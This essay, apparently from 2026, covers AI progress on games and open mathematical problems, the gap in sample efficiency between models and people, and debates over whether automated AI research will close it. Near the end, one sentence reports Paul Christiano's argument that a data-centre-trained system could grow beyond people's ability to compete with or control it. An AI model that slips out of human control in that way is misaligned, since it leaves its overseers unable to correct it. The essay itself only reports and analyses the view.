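Progress on Slay the Spire is harder to interpret, because players have written so much about it. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) found that in about six months, the best models went from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they win at most 20% of the time.

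Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which ranges from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (it described 11 such tasks in October). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee. The common factor in benchmark scores evidently leaves out something these jobs require, although a pass mark doesn't measure how close the models came.

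### New theorems

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the view that models can do only what resembles their training data. In 2026, AI settled several famous open problems whose answers were not in any training set.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model proved that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

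On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning there is probably no fast way to do it. For example, the standard method for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

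On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

The human role differed across these results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because an expert gave some of the direction, the proof doesn't clearly show what Claude could have done alone. In the unit distance case, the nine outside mathematicians checked a proof the model had already found.

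The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much computation produced it. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines, and a version posted five days later had 76,000. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, 30,000 tries give it a 95% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker can reject the failures. Mathematics is about as well suited to repeated attempts as a subject can be, because every attempt starts from the same statement and a computer can check the result.

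Making many attempts can't be the whole explanation, though. If a proof needed 100 steps and the model chose each one at random from ten plausible options, its chance of success would be one in 10¹⁰⁰, and no amount of computation would make up for that. The model has to be good at choosing steps, even in an argument nobody has written before.

This contradicts von Werra's remark that "if we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now", if the remark means that models can't go beyond what people have written. Von Werra could answer that models now make their own superhuman data in subjects where answers can be checked reliably, since a developer can train on every proof that passes the check. But a model has to solve an unsolved problem before it can train on the solution, because no person has written that solution down.

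### Solving a new problem and learning a new field

Solving new problems in a field one has practised heavily is a different ability from learning a new field from little material, and mathematicians do both. A student who read 30 books of 100,000 words and 300 papers of 10,000 words before proving something new in number theory would have read 6 million words. The trillion tokens collected for Qwen2.5-Math are more than 160,000 times as much, and they don't include the practice problems that models attempt during reinforcement learning. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because those tokens cover all of mathematics at every level.

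The theorems are evidence of only the first ability. They don't narrow the gap in sample efficiency, and they don't show that data was unimportant to recent gains, since developers have given models more practice tasks in mathematics than in most other subjects.

Models' results in mathematics weaken the claim that training data helps mainly on tasks close to it, though how much depends on what "close" means. If a task is close only when the data contains a similar solution, the claim is false for mathematics, at least where a proof needs a new construction. If any two mathematics problems count as close, the claim can still be true, but it then allows for a great deal of original work. Patel makes a comparison with a student who needs hundreds of teachers to learn to polish a Word file. This fits the second meaning badly, because no one would expect such a student to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

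A developer could test whether a model can learn a new field of mathematics by removing one branch, such as knot theory, from all of its training data. The model would then get a textbook and a few dozen solved problems, and be compared with graduate students who start from the same material. Removing the branch completely would be difficult because its ideas appear in other subjects, and retraining a leading model for one experiment would be very expensive.

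Until someone tries this, unfamiliar games offer the best evidence on whether general learning has improved. In Earthborne Rangers, as in ARC-AGI-3, models improved within months from learning almost nothing during play to learning about as well as people. This further weakens the claim that general learning has improved little, at least for learning within a single session.

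## Whether the gap limits what AI can automate

Models now learn some unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people need, but developers still use far more data than a person would to add a lasting skill. Even if that never changes, AI might still do most office work, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Patel himself makes this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Nobody would train a programmer who had to read every public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to become competent, because the reading would take up most of a career and the programmer could then work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model on all that code in one run, and thousands of copies can then work at once.

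### What wasteful training costs per use

The spreadsheets that former bankers built for OpenAI's Mercury project provide a rough example. Assume that:

- 100 experts produce 5,000 practice tasks in a year, for $31 million.
- Training on each task costs $2,400 in computation a year, or $12 million for all of them, and the developer pays this every year for ten years as it replaces its models.
- Training one new banker costs $100,000 in supervision and lost output, and the banker then builds one spreadsheet a week for ten years, or about 500.

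The model's training costs $151 million over the ten years. The cost per spreadsheet depends on how many bankers' work the model does.

| Bankers whose work the model does | Spreadsheets in ten years | Model's training cost per spreadsheet | Banker's training cost per spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | $604 | $200 |
| 1,510 | 755,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 100,000 | 50 million | $3 | $200 |

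The comparison leaves out the banker's salary and the cost of running the model. It also leaves out schooling and pretraining, because both support many other skills.

Under these assumptions, inefficient training pays for itself once a model does the work of about 1,500 people. A learning method that needed a tenth of the data and computation would lower that number to about 150. The gap therefore matters little for common skills, but it could make rare skills, such as knowing how a single company does things, too expensive to automate.

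### Work that keeps producing unfamiliar problems

The calculation assumes that developers know in advance what to train for. Patel thinks they do for many white-collar tasks, and notes that some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for companies to automate long before modern AI. In other jobs, problems far from anything in the training data come up every day. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs. In June, he said he would bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, largely because AI makes them more productive.

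That bet also depends on how much software companies want. Suppose models do 80% of the work on each project, so an engineer can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Companies will need more engineers if they want more than five times as much software, and fewer if they want less. So Patel could lose the bet even if models still can't handle unfamiliar problems.

A model may also solve an unfamiliar problem using information in its prompt, as leading models now do with new games, but this helps less with a job that takes months to learn. In November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still judged models to be worse than people at almost everything. Patel's example was that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but can't replace his video editor.

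Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the interest in human-like learning leads the field in the wrong direction. In a comment on Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares pursuing it to building a career by fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. He says the brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but copying it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods, while existing methods are certain to produce models that change how people live.

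Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling what works, but that comparing models with people shows which problems companies still have to solve. He added that if models are this useful without learning efficiently, models that did would be far more powerful. Patel and Lambert hardly disagree about the facts. Lambert's objection is about where to spend research effort, and it could be right even if the gap prevented models from doing many jobs.

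### Asking automated researchers to close the gap

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compared this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. The automated researchers would have to discover how to learn efficiently without being able to do it themselves. One reader of the June essay called the plan circular. Another answered that an inefficient system can still find an efficient method, though the search may take a lot of resources. Evolution supports that answer, since natural selection is very wasteful but produced people, who learn efficiently, although it took an extremely long time.

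Patel has since changed his mind about the plan. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He doesn't deny the gap in learning, but he now expects AI to find the missing methods.

Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. Models have settled hard, well-defined problems by persisting and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields, though they have shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI company can profit from a training recipe that works even if nobody knows why. He also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two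 years earlier from ideas already available. A more efficient learning method might likewise be an untried combination of known ideas.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR considered its estimate substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

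However, faster research does not necessarily lead to better learning. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that AI agents are speeding up the production of RL environments, for instance by helping to interview human experts. Developers could then cover more occupations each year even if models still learn as inefficiently as before.

Patel sees the importance of data as a reason for optimism. He thinks public pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without knowing any other field, so automated researchers could too. But automated researchers can't write the expert demonstrations, in fields such as law, that Patel emphasised in June.

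Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be better than any person at the engineering behind large training runs. Lambert expects this to speed up research by making experiments much easier, but not to make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

### Jobs that leave no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that no improvement in sample efficiency would help with most jobs, because the relevant data doesn't exist. The web has plenty of advice on how to negotiate or raise money, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting models to program as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI developers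 face the same lack of data for most other kinds of work.

Reed also doubts that developers can simulate the missing data. Automated researchers can't reliably grade a job they don't yet understand. Even in programming, Reed notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software projects. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts. Nobody knows which of two new products customers will prefer until a company offers them, and a simulated customer has only the preferences its designer guessed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed similarly argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator,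 so a learner has to keep updating its approximations.

Reed concludes that developers can get the data only by deploying models across the economy, or by building and running parts of it themselves. This is a good argument that models will need contact with real work, but it doesn't show that sample efficiency is irrelevant. First-time founders also have no record of successful negotiations with investors. They learn from general advice, from dealing with people in other settings, and from perhaps 50 meetings. If a developer could arrange 1,000 real negotiations a week, a model that needed a million would take 19 years to learn, while one that needed 50 would have enough after the first day. Models would still need to be deployed, but better sample efficiency could greatly reduce how long they take to learn.

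Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI could only learn from recordings of the one person in that role.

Companies may also refuse to share such records, since their private knowledge often sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them, though this would slow learning because developers couldn't combine data from different companies. It guesses that AI will learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year after automated researchers find an efficient method.

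### Shortages during automated research

Forethought argues that automated researchers could overcome data shortages by finding a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as people. Although trained networks generalise badly, learning algorithms tend to carry over well to new domains. For example, researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought lists several ways to make learning more efficient, including better training from scratch, stronger in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

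Before that can happen, AI has to automate AI research and then make rapid progress at it. Forethought considers how a shortage in the quantity, quality or coverage of data would affect this stage. A shortage in quantity should matter least, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and better algorithms need less of it.

Data quality could be more of a problem. Developers now improve it by paying the best human experts for examples or having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once models surpass those experts, nobody can supply better examples, so models will have to make their own by thinking for longer or practising on problems whose answers they can check. Forethought expects this to be possible but harder.

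When an AI invents a new technique, the only training data about it is what that AI wrote down, whereas the Transformer has a large literature. A model that learns inefficiently may therefore work with its own discoveries less well than humans would. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers could compensate by having models write many varied explanations and examples, but this takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from text written by people.

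Forethought argues that data shortages will delay AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the delays compound, so that the second advance takes 2.25 times as long as it would have and the third 3.4 times, all three take 18 months and the acceleration disappears. This could happen if each new method were further from anything people had written about. Forethought expects the delays to shrink instead, because they end once models can learn new ideas from little material. It would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

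Forethought is more worried about computation, because some algorithms improve models more when training runs are larger, and the supply of chips would grow slowly compared with the pace of automated research. Forethought thinks that holding the size of training runs fixed could plausibly prevent the acceleration if it halved the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Judging a learning algorithm without real work

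Reed and Forethought both think trained networks generalise poorly and expect models to need data from real workplaces before they can do most jobs. They disagree about whether automated researchers could find and recognise a good general learning algorithm before trying it on a wide range of real work.

Forethought proposes developing learning methods on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then testing them on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. Researchers would keep the methods that transfer and add a few real-world tasks as a check. Patel suggests tests that don't depend on a particular method, such as how quickly a model masters a new video game, or how quickly one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

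Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a diverse set of real problems, which he points out evolution had. Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution, because people learned abstract mathematics even though natural selection did nothing to prepare them for it. Both are partly right. Human learning works far beyond the conditions that shaped it, but those conditions included finding food, raising children and dealing with rivals, which are more varied than a collection of programming tasks.

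The history of the Transformer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers know it is general because they later tried it on many other problems, and they have mostly forgotten the methods that did well on one problem and failed on the next. But most of those trials used text, images and sound, which automated researchers could also use inside a data centre.

One test would not be enough, because a system built for a single benchmark can score as well on it as a general model, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. Testing on many different kinds of tasks reduces this risk. AI companies can also run tests in their own offices, and Reed acknowledges that they already learn from being their own customers for programming and for some marketing and legal work. Since Forethought also wants a few real tasks, the dispute is partly about how many would be enough.

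Researchers could start to settle the disagreement between Forethought and Reed without automated researchers. They could rank several learning methods by how few examples each needs to learn unfamiliar digital tasks, then have each method learn a few real jobs from the same small set of examples. The ranking should mostly stay the same on the real jobs if Forethought is right, and often change if Reed is.

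AI could also become very powerful without learning most jobs. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

### What three researchers expect

In September, Patel (2026) asked three people who train models for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, answered that AI might do extremely well at anything developers turn into a test or practice environment but still fall short in the real world. He thinks this outcome is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises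 to some extent.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that each new model amazes people, but after a month they notice that it has poor judgement and doesn't check its own work. These weaknesses limit the benefit of its other abilities, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, was more concerned about how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are far from it, progress may require a discovery that they can't make. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese summary and partial transcript of the discussion, O'Neill distinguishes research towards a clear target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days people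 suspected that predicting the next token would not lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the loss. Automated researchers that tried only to improve the measures of that time might never have chosen next-token prediction, the method behind today's language models.

The researchers also discussed a difficulty with learning from deployment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel had suggested that copies of a model could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, perhaps becoming superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for one company, a model trained on demonstrations or by distillation starts to lose its general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Real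 work could therefore supply the data Reed wants, but models might not be able to retain much of it.

Their forecasts differed most on research:

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can handle a complex month-long project | About 1 year, with uneven ability | 3 years | About 1 year, or 2 if it has to work through a web browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
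| AI surpasses top experts at all work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years | About 5 years | 5 to 10 years |

Schulman considers AI research relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks automating it is practically the same as surpassing experts in every field, because so many tasks require continual learning and the use of very long records, and models still do badly at both. If O'Neill is right, companies can't count on automated research to close the gap, because they would have to close much of it before they could automate the research.

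Opinions outside this group vary at least as much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Millidge expects some fields to lag even after AI surpasses experts in most others, because nobody will have used the computation needed to teach models those fields. The same problem arises in the spreadsheet example, where training a model for an occupation of 500 people cost three times as much per spreadsheet as training the people.
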